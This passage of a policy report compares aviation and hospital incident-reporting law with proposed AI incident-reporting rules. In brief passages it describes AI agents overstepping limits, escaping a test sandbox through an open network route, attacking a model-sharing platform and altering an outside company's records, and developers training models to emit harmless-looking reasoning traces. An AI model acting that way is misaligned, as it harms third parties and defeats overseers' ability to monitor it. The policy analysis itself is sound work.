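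The developer, however, may change its behaviour if reasoning traces regularly help plaintiffs. It could stop storing them, or train its models to produce traces that look harmless. Investigators would then lose evidence they need, as they would if pilots switched off their recorders. The Canadian court answered that the law should not reward people for threatening to disobey it, but that answer works only when the law requires the recording. US federal law does not generally require developers to record and keep reasoning traces, so a developer that never stores them may be breaking no law. A duty to keep them, perhaps in exchange for limits on publication, would resemble the arrangement that pilots accepted in 1964.

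Victims may also need the traces more than the Halifax passengers needed the recording. The pilots could testify about what they remembered, but nobody can question an AI agent under oath. Running the same model again may also produce different behaviour. A trace may be the best evidence available, although experts would have to check it against the logs because it can give an incomplete or misleading account of why a model acted. Under the Canadian test, this need favours releasing the traces to the parties, with conditions to protect trade secrets and users' private information.

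Annex 13 does not define the recordings it protects, so any AI law based on it would have to supply a definition. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) complains that this gap leaves each state to decide, and wants the term to include any recording made in a cockpit, whatever device produced it. In the Shoreham case, the High Court was more willing to release film from privately fitted cameras than it might have been to release recordings from a mandatory device. The definition would matter more for AI, because almost everything an agent does leaves a digital record. One as broad as IFALPA's would cover the logs as well as the traces, and could leave a victim with very little evidence.

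## Aviation's voluntary safety reporting programmes

Annex 13 applies after an accident or serious incident, but most mistakes in aviation lead to neither. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude and corrects it may be the only person who knows. To learn about such mistakes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers protection to individuals who report to NASA, employees who report through their companies, and companies that report themselves.

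### Reporting to NASA

AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a pilots' association guide, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency launched a voluntary programme in April 1975 and arranged that August for NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, to receive the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard can file.

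NASA handles a report in these steps:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form and puts contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA may contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
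4. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. It warns the FAA about urgent hazards and publishes regular findings.

The reporter gets two separate protections. The first is a binding regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

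The second protection applies when the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
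- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on 1 March and files a report with NASA on 8 March. A controller who noticed the error also tells the FAA, which records a violation and decides on a 30-day suspension. The pilot produces the stamped strip that proves the report was filed, so the FAA waives the suspension. If the pilot makes the same mistake two years later, the earlier violation rules out a second waiver. The pilot can still report to NASA, and the FAA still can't use that report, but it can suspend the licence on a controller's evidence.

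This arrangement spares pilots a problem that AI developers face. When a developer discloses a secret incident, a lawsuit goes from possible to likely. Filing with NASA doesn't make the FAA more likely to discover a pilot's violation, and it reduces the penalty if the FAA does find out. Filing is therefore worthwhile even when the chance of getting caught is small. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver.

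Neither protection covers lawsuits. Section 91.25 binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger could ask the pilot for any copy of the report the pilot had kept. In practice, NASA's removal of names gives the pilot some protection, because the passenger's lawyer would struggle to learn from NASA that a particular pilot had filed a report.

### Reporting through the airline

In the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees of airlines and repair stations report to a committee that includes their employer. The company, the FAA and usually a labour union sign an agreement, and any of them can withdraw at any time. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a committee with one representative each from management, the employees and the FAA. They decide by consensus, meaning each can accept the result even if it isn't their first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation,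 the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

Suppose a mechanic reports fitting the wrong part. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the mechanic, and the airline can't use the report for discipline. In return, the mechanic must complete any corrective action the committee requires, such as retraining. If the mechanic refuses, the committee excludes the report and the FAA may investigate. The airline can still discipline the mechanic using evidence it obtained independently.

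The committee excludes reckless and intentional violations, as well as events outside the employee's work, and may exclude repeated violations. If an excluded report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA and the company can use all of the material, including the committee's interviews. For most other excluded reports, the FAA's representative may pass on only basic facts, such as the date, place, flight number and apparent violation. Investigators must then collect their own evidence.

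The FAA's rule would settle whether an investigator may use a report as a lead, which Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act leaves open. Under the FAA's approach, the Commerce Department could tell investigators that a developer's agent had altered an outside company's records on 3 May, but not that engineers had flagged the open network route on 10 April. Investigators could still demand the developer's records and find the engineers' ticket themselves.

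The programme also makes it easier to come forward late, because the committee doesn't hold a delay against an employee if the FAA has no other evidence of the event. If a report implicates a colleague, the committee can invite the colleague to file one too. The colleague has a reason to accept, since declining may lead to an FAA investigation.

### When a company reports itself

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for companies. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* traces it to 1992, when the FAA offered to forgo fines for violations that companies found, reported and fixed. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a company must meet five conditions:

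1. It tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learns of it elsewhere.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. The violation doesn't call into question whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company immediately stopped the conduct that caused the violation.
5. It has a repair plan that satisfies the FAA, or is developing one, and the plan ends with an audit of whether the repair worked.

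If an airline discovers that it has skipped a required inspection on six planes, it has 24 hours to notify its FAA inspector and must stop flying the planes until it has inspected them. If the inspector and a senior manager accept the disclosure, a written report is normally due within 10 business days, though the airline can take up to 30 calendar days. In the report, the airline names up to five root causes, explains why the violation wasn't reckless, and lists who will make each repair and when. The FAA then monitors the work and closes the case without action only after the airline has finished the repairs and the audit.

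A company takes a risk by filing a disclosure, because the FAA can use the entire report as evidence if it rejects the disclosure for not meeting the conditions. The agency can also reject a disclosure later if the company fails to carry out the repair. Individual employees get protection only if the company's faulty procedures caused their violation, they didn't act recklessly or intentionally, and both they and the company reported promptly. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a case in which a federal appeals court supported an individual's claim to protection under the programme.

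The FAA has not always held airlines to the programme's terms. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in dozens of planes, but an FAA supervisor allowed it to keep flying some of them for days. Congress tightened the programme in 2012. The text in Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* requires inspectors to verify that airlines are correcting the underlying causes, and to check that nobody has already found a violation with the same causes. A supervisor must also review each disclosure.

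| | NASA's reporting system | Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who sees a hazard | Employees of participating companies | Airlines, repair stations and other regulated companies |
| Deadline | 10 days, for the penalty waiver | Flexible, and none if the FAA has no other evidence | 24 hours after detection |
| What the reporter gains | No use of the report by FAA enforcement, and usually no fine or suspension | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report | No FAA action |
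| What the reporter must do afterwards | Nothing | Complete any corrective action | Repair the cause and audit the repair |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate acts, a violation in the past five years | Crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification, reckless or deliberate acts | Reckless or deliberate acts, doubts about the company's qualifications |

### What the public and crash victims can obtain

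When the FAA created its confidentiality rules in 2001, it explained that airlines had also been unwilling to let safety data leave their premises because people might obtain it from the government under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress had responded in 1996 with 49 U.S.C. 40123, which bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage reports it needs and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety duties. Since 2024 the statute has also covered third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

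14 CFR Part 193 implements the statute. According to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the FAA must refuse public-records requests for information it has designated as protected. It can share the information with other agencies that need it for safety or security and that promise in writing to protect it. It releases subpoenaed information only if the company agrees or a court orders it. Part 193 does not protect the same facts if the FAA gets them from another source. According to CustomsMobile, the FAA may also disclose reports to correct a continuing danger or to pursue a crime.

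A second statute, 49 U.S.C. 44735, exempts certain voluntary reports from public-records requests without requiring the FAA to make those findings first. It lists the Aviation Safety Action Program but not the company disclosure programme, which the FAA protects through Part 193. Both protections restrict what the government can release, but neither stops a crash victim's lawyer from asking the airline for its copy.

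US courts have disagreed about whether an airline must hand over its pilots' voluntary safety reports in a lawsuit. In December 1995 an American Airlines plane hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Victims' families sued and asked for reports that pilots had made under the airline's safety action programme. In 1997 a federal trial court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for the reports. It thought that forced disclosure would make pilots less willing to report, but it allowed plaintiffs to overcome the privilege by showing a strong enough need.

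In August 2006 a Comair plane tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. Comair wanted to withhold its employees' safety reports, but in 2008 a federal trial court in Kentucky refused to recognise a privilege for them. The court noted that Congress had addressed the confidentiality of these reports without protecting them from discovery.

Neither ruling binds other courts, but later legislation supports the Lexington court's reading. Section 44735, which Congress passed in 2012 and amended in 2020 and 2024, still restricts only disclosure to the public by the FAA and other federal agencies. For cockpit recordings, by contrast, Congress limited discovery in lawsuits.

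Moran's bill would therefore give an AI developer's report stronger protection from plaintiffs than an American airline can count on for its employees' safety reports. The FAA's programmes are a good precedent for limiting how regulators can use a report, but a much weaker one for keeping it from victims.

Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention sets international standards for safety management, including routine reporting. Under paragraph 2.1 of its Appendix 3, as Desjardin summarises it, states must not allow safety information to be used in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations, unless an exception applies. States must protect voluntary reports in this way, and ICAO recommends that they do the same for compulsory ones.

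The mention of organisations matters because ICAO's older *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information* defined inappropriate use in terms of proceedings against "operational personnel", such as pilots and mechanics. It made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and for cases where disclosure was necessary for justice and that need outweighed the harm to future reporting. Annex 19 also requires protection to be balanced against the administration of justice. Even the international rule is therefore qualified, and closer to the privilege in the Cali case than to Moran's bar on discovery.

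### Protecting engineers from their employers

Aviation's best-known protections are for people who could lose their licences. AI engineers don't have such licences, but they can lose a job, a promotion or valuable shares. The limit on company discipline in the Aviation Safety Action Program is therefore the part of aviation's system that would help them most.

Suppose the engineer who set up the sandbox left the network route open by mistake and notices before any agent finds it. If admitting the mistake could mean dismissal, the engineer may close the route and say nothing. The developer then never checks its other sandboxes for the same error. Under an aviation-style programme, the engineer could report the mistake to a committee, help check the other sandboxes and keep the job.

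Whistleblower laws only partly meet this need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes whistleblower protection one of its main recommendations for making AI companies more open. But those laws mostly help people who expose others' wrongdoing or a serious danger, and the engineer in this example is confessing to a mistake that may have broken no law.

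A developer could set up such a committee without waiting for Congress. Management could appoint one member, engineers could elect another, and an outside evaluator could take the FAA's place. The developer would promise in employment contracts not to punish employees for honest mistakes they report, with exceptions for recklessness and deliberate violations.

AI engineers might not trust a similar programme. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run the airline programme but hardly exist in the AI industry. An engineer elected by colleagues to take the union's place would still work for the company, and an evaluator that relied on the company for access might be reluctant to challenge it.

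The developer's lawyers might also object. The committee's files would contain candid accounts of mistakes, and a court that followed the Lexington ruling would let plaintiffs obtain them. The engineer's report could then help prove the case against the developer, so a promise that protects the engineer can increase the developer's legal exposure. This is a practical reason to give such reports at least a qualified privilege, since the developer may otherwise prefer not to set up the programme.

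Sending reports to an outside body, as pilots send theirs to NASA, would keep them out of the company's files, but the law would have to override confidentiality agreements that forbid engineers to share such information. Removing names would also hide the source less well than it does in aviation, because many airlines fly the same model of plane but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. Readers could identify OpenAI from a report that agents had left a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing models, even if the report didn't name the company. The body could combine several reports or wait before publishing them, though other developers would then get their warnings later.

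### Forgiving a developer that reports itself

The company disclosure programme is the closest of the three to what AI developers want, because a company that reports its own failure escapes a penalty. But it would help the developer in the hypothetical incident much less than they might expect.

The developer discovered the incident on 20 June, so it would have to notify the regulator by 21 June. Meeting that deadline might not be enough, because the FAA ordinarily rejects disclosures connected with an accident or incident. The warning of 10 April would cause more trouble, because the FAA defines recklessness as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. If managers had read the warning and gone ahead, a regulator using that definition could reject the disclosure and use the whole report against the developer.

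The programme is best at rewarding companies that find a hazard before it hurts anyone. If the developer had reported the open route by 11 April, closed it at once and agreed to check its other sandboxes, it could have qualified for protection. Closing the route would also have prevented the agent from using it on 3 May.

A waiver also requires a rule that the company has broken. Airlines operate under detailed regulations on inspections, training and maintenance, so an airline and the FAA can usually tell which violation a waiver covers. No US federal regulation requires AI developers to close network routes in their sandboxes. California's SB 53 comes closer because it lets the state fine large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework promised isolated test environments, an open route might be a violation. A waiver could then apply,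 but relying on published promises would also give developers another reason to keep them vague.

A waiver is worth little when most of the cost comes from lawsuits. In the earlier example of a secret incident that would cost its developer $40 million, disclosure paid if the chance of exposure was above 38 percent. Suppose that $1 million of the $40 million is a fine, the maximum under SB 53 for one violation. Waiving it for developers that report lowers the threshold only to

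(39 − 2) / (40 + 60) = 0.37,

or 37 percent. An airline that missed an inspection without hurting anyone is in a different position, because it has no victims to compensate and the fine may be its main legal cost. This suggests offering AI developers the waiver for near misses and hazards, where it could remove most of the legal risk, and not expecting it to bring out incidents with victims.

The programme also depends on inspection. An airline has to report before the FAA finds the violation, and FAA inspectors regularly examine its records and planes. If nobody inspects AI developers' sandboxes, a developer can keep quiet about a problem and lose nothing unless somebody leaks it or an agent escapes. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could make discovery more likely, as could Commerce's power to inspect records under Moran's bill.

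Unlike the FAA's programme, Moran's bill offers its protection even if the developer was reckless or doesn't fix the problem. Requiring a fix and excluding reckless conduct would bring the bill closer to the aviation model that its supporters might cite. But a developer unsure whether a regulator would call its conduct reckless might then write a more guarded report. One solution would be to copy the committee's rule on excluded reports, so that a rejected disclosure could prompt an investigation but couldn't be used as evidence in it.

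Wei and Heim worry that the kind of cooperation the FAA's programmes rely on could let AI companies gain too much influence over their regulator. The Southwest case shows how this can happen even with inspectors, written conditions and decades of experience. An AI agency would also oversee far fewer companies, and its staff might hope to work for them later. If the agency published how many disclosures it accepted from each developer and how many repairs it checked, outsiders could see if it was forgiving everything.

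### Compulsory reports and just culture in Europe

American aviation mostly offers protection in exchange for voluntary reports, whereas EU Regulation 376/2014 requires some reports and also protects the people who make them. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and other aviation staff must report listed events within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which must tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the event. Staff can also voluntarily report anything else they consider a hazard. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send the authorities preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

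The regulation bases its protections on just culture, the practice of not punishing honest mistakes that people report while punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, and must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Authorities may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. The protections don't cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

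The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues for applying aviation principles to incident reporting under the EU's AI Act. Both systems already require reports of serious events, and Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate after they report. Adding the deadlines from the EU's aviation reporting rules, Regulation 376/2014, would make it harder for a company to send a first report with little detail and never explain the cause.

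Adopting its limits on punishment would be a larger change. If the AI Office could not open proceedings over an unintentional violation that it learned of only from the report, a developer would have less reason to hide an incident that nobody else had noticed. Victims could still sue, because the limits would apply only to the authorities. A developer that had ignored an obvious danger would lose the protection.

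The change would be easier to make for general-purpose models than for many high-risk systems. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a promise to forgive violations of those requirements would mean little. The rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable, so their developers can be fined now.

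An aviation-style rule would probably not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because the AI Office could have learned about it from the company's public announcement. It would probably not have helped with the German wiki incident either, because outsiders discovered it. The rule would matter if an agent entered a company's servers, changed nothing obvious and left before anyone noticed. The developer could then tell the AI Office without giving it grounds for a fine, but someone would still need to tell the affected company.

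## What legal protection has done to reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Supporters of legal protection for AI incident reports predict that it will lead people to report more, and that the extra reports will make accidents rarer. Evidence from aviation supports the first prediction fairly well, but evidence from medicine and cybersecurity supports it much less. There is little evidence for the second prediction in any of the three fields.

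### Denmark's reporting law

In 1997, before Danish aviation incident reports gained legal protection, the country's aviation regulator had to reveal their contents under the freedom of information act. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007).

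In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television. Parliament unanimously changed the law. The new system began in August 2001, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes its terms. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report listed events or risk a fine. Someone who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality commits an offence.

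In the first year of a new reporting system, Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports from controllers, up from 15 the year before. The new system required reports of lesser events, such as a departure from a clearance or a failed radio, as well as losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The old system had apparently recorded almost nothing but losses of separation, because Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the source of these figures, also gives 15 as the previous year's number of those. Reports of losses of separation rose to between 40 and 50, and this roughly threefold increase is a fairer measure than the 65-fold increase in all reports of how much more willing controllers had become to report the same kind of event.

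Pilots had filed reports under the old system too, but they filed over 75 percent more under the new one, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), an ICAO paper that Denmark presented. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, so the increase lasted.

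Besides protecting reporters, the reform made reporting compulsory. At the same time, Naviair set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, who replied to each reporter on receiving the report and again after analysing it. Controllers could file electronically, and twice a year they met in groups to discuss incidents, with radar replays where possible. The Danish figures don't show the effect of immunity separately from the effects of the fine, the easier form or the feedback.

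The fall in reports after 1997 is in some ways better evidence about confidentiality, because fewer things seem to have changed at once. Reports also fell in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines plane abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because a tractor was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the journalist Moxon, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the prosecution to a 50 percent drop in incident reports. In both countries the people who stopped reporting were individuals afraid for themselves, so the drops are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

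There is also some evidence that flying in Denmark became safer. Reports there revealed many runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. The regulator traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The total number of reports held steady, so pilots had probably not just stopped reporting. But the numbers are small, and there is no comparison with a similar airport that had no campaign, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the campaign caused.

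### Fifty years of reports to NASA

From 1968 to 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collected reports of near misses between aircraft, and at first it promised immunity to those who filed them. It withdrew the promise after about a year. The number of reports then fell so far that the agency abandoned the scheme, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980).

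The FAA tried again in 1975, again offering immunity, but few people reported. Many pilots and controllers believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from the earlier study. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, and their number rose about tenfold. Since the FAA had offered immunity both times, NASA's independence probably accounts for much of the difference. However, the FAA also had to agree to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database before aviation associations would recommend the system to their members.

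Three years later the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver of penalties. At the time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. The system's managers replied that they had checked about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. A congressman who examined Bond's cases found that about 28 percent of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA about them.

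They compromised by limiting the waiver, from July 1979, to people who had filed the report themselves and had no previous violation. Defenders of the broader waiver had feared that people would stop reporting, but over the long run reports increased, from about 400 a month when the system began to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reynard, who directed the system, drew a lesson from this history that bears directly on AI bills. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard thought that such a programme might succeed without waiving penalties for the conduct itself, but that it had to bar the use of reports against the people who filed them.

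NASA's system has also led to specific fixes. Eisenbraun describes a case in which controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report NASA had received. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the system issued 130 alerts about possible hazards in its first three months and that the FAA and others responded to 108 of them. By April 2026 the system had issued more than 8,150 alerts.

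It is harder to say how many accidents this prevented. Bond told Congress that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified. The aviation associations disagreed, though their members benefited from the waiver. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system contributed to several major changes, including the rule against nonessential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

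### Why more reports do not mean more accidents

The number of reports, R, depends on the number of incidents, N, and the share of them that people report, r:

R = N × r.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents a year and people report 10 percent of them. After a reform, incidents fall to 800 and people report half. The industry is safer, but reports have risen from 100 to 400. Without an independent estimate of the number of incidents or the reporting rate, nobody can distinguish this from a year in which incidents quadrupled and the reporting rate stayed the same.

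The number of reports also depends on the volume of activity. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39 percent. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is not evidence that flying became safer or that pilots became less willing to report.

A new reporting channel can also draw reports away from an existing one. From 2001 to 2011, NASA's system took in 25,293 reports from air traffic controllers. Of these, 17,216 came through a new FAA programme for controllers, all from late 2009 onwards, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Reports that controllers sent directly to NASA peaked at 1,689 in 2006 and fell to 56 in 2011, so someone who counted only those would have wrongly concluded that controllers had almost stopped reporting.

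People who run reporting systems also struggle to interpret changes in the number of reports. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, describes a drop from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested winter weather, holiday traffic and better safety as explanations, but added that members might be reporting less. The FAA advises against using the reports NASA collects to measure trends, because most are never verified and an unknown number of incidents go unreported. It considers them useful for finding hazards that deserve further study.

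Report counts also don't measure candour. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, spent two years following an unnamed organisation where 400 of the 1,400 staff worked directly with a dangerous process. At first, staff reported incidents to their managers, who responded with reprimands or extra training. Fear of worse consequences encouraged staff to file reports that quickly confessed to human error, which ended the inquiry. One employee admitted to hiding the truth after the manager guessed the wrong cause.

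About six months into the study, the organisation let staff report confidentially to colleagues who knew the work. Staff then filed more reports, with more detail. In interviews, they said this was mainly because they could "make a difference", and that the end of punishment mattered less. Dekker and Laursen studied only one organisation and give no before-and-after totals. But the quick confessions closely resemble the short, true and uninformative reports that an AI developer could file under the state laws. Protecting reports may do little to improve their quality if nobody competent asks follow-up questions.

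### The hospital privilege of 2005

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is the closest American precedent for a law that lets a company withhold its own analysis from the people it has harmed. Under the act, hospitals can voluntarily send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects and analyses reports from many hospitals.

The privilege covers "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, as well as the hospital's deliberations within its system for collecting them. Plaintiffs can't obtain this material in discovery or use it as evidence in federal or state court, and no one can get it through public-records requests. The act has narrow exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime, once a judge has reviewed it in private.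 The act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

The privilege does not cover medical records or information that exists separately from the reporting system. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose. The patient's lawyer can get the chart, which will show the dose. If the hospital then writes an analysis for its patient safety organisation and finds that two drugs had nearly identical labels, the lawyer can't get the analysis but can question the nurse about the labels.

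Ten years after the rules took effect, 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 97 percent of those found it valuable, according to *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The Affordable Care Act gave larger hospitals an incentive besides the privilege, since those that wanted contracts with certain insurance plans had to work with such an organisation or adopt an alternative safety programme.

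Sharing lessons with other hospitals proved harder. The act provided for a national database, but HHS OIG found that 31 of 74 patient safety organisations could not contribute to it because they did not use the government's standard reporting formats. HHS OIG also lists hospitals' difficulty navigating the legal protections among the programme's main challenges. A hospital unsure whether the privilege will hold has a reason to write less, or to pay a lawyer to advise on what it can write.

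The inspectors measured harm without relying on hospitals' reports by having doctors and nurses review samples of Medicare patients' records. They found that 27 percent of patients had suffered harm during a hospital stay in 2008, just before the programme began operating, and 25 percent in 2018. HHS OIG's *The PSO Program* describes harm as persistent. This comparison gives little support to the idea that a broad privilege and wide participation are enough to make hospitals much safer, though it can't show that the privilege failed, since harm might have risen without it.

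In 2008, hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of harmful events, often because staff did not recognise an event as something to report. Legal protection can't make people report what they haven't recognised as an incident. By the 2018 review, hospitals were missing about half, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. If the two reviews measured this in the same way, and each harmed patient suffered one event, hospitals would have recorded about 4 events per 100 patients in 2008 and about 12 in 2018, although the rate of harm barely changed.

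Electronic records and reporting software also spread during those ten years, so the privilege may not explain the better capture rate. Compulsory reporting did not solve underreporting either. HHS OIG found that hospitals failed to report many of the events that Medicare's administrators and the states expected them to report.

### When a state requires the same record

The 2005 act did not settle whether a hospital can protect a report that its state already requires it to write. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of Luvetta Goff, who had died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, asked for an incident report that a surgical nurse had entered in the hospital's patient safety system. The surgeons argued that the federal privilege covered everything in that system. A divided Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that storing the report there did not make it privileged,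 because state regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports.

The federal health department took a similar view in guidance published in 2016. Under that guidance, a record that a hospital creates to meet a state duty is not protected work product, but a separate analysis for a patient safety organisation can be. Later that year, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the Kentucky court narrowed its position. A hospital that had met its state reporting duties could keep the rest of its safety system confidential, and judges would have reason to review it only if the hospital had failed to meet those duties.

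Florida went further in favour of patients. In 2004, its voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the family of Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe brain injury, asked for such records. The hospital handed over only some, claiming the rest were protected work product. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that the federal privilege did not cover reports that state law required the hospital to create or keep, and that the federal act did not override the amendment. An Illinois appeals court, by contrast, upheld the privilege in 2018 for incident reports that a hospital had sent to its patient safety organisation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Kentucky and Florida cases.

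Hospitals had federal legal protection for more than a decade without knowing exactly what it covered in their own state. Federal protection for AI incident reports could create similar uncertainty because of state reporting laws. If a developer sent the same account to a state and to the Commerce Department under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a plaintiff could request the copy sent to the state and argue that the developer had to create it anyway. Moran's bill refers to information submitted under the act but does not specify how a court should treat a duplicate. The hospital cases are another reason to separate a factual report from a protected analysis of causes.

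### Offers in Michigan and apologies elsewhere

In 2001, without waiting for new legal protection, the University of Michigan's health system tried to reduce lawsuits by starting to investigate harm to patients and tell them what it found. It apologised and offered compensation if it decided the care had been unreasonable. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

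*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the programme was fully running, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters (36 percent), and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (65 percent). The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Spending on compensation and on lawyers fell by about 60 percent.

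The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. Richard Boothman, a co-author, had led the programme. The health system also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could admit fault and pay without first persuading several parties with different interests. Lower compensation might mean that there were fewer injuries or that patients accepted less money than a court would have awarded. When Kachalia and other colleagues later compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar approach with hospitals that had not, they found smaller gains, but none of the adopters' liability records got worse.

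Disclosure therefore need not cause the increase in lawsuits that lawyers fear, at least when it comes with an offer of payment. Like Michigan's health system, an AI developer usually controls both the investigation and the money. But hospital patients usually know that something went wrong, whereas the victims of an AI incident may not.

Most American states have apology laws, which offer weaker protection. They stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, though most of the laws cover only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that patients would then sue less.

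McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the effect of apology laws using eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer. The data covered 90 percent of the country's physicians in one specialty and included claims that ended without payment, which public databases leave out. For physicians who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. For surgeons, they had no substantial effect on either. An earlier study by Ho and Liu (2011), *Does Sorry Work?*, found that the laws sped up settlements, but it used a database of paid claims only.

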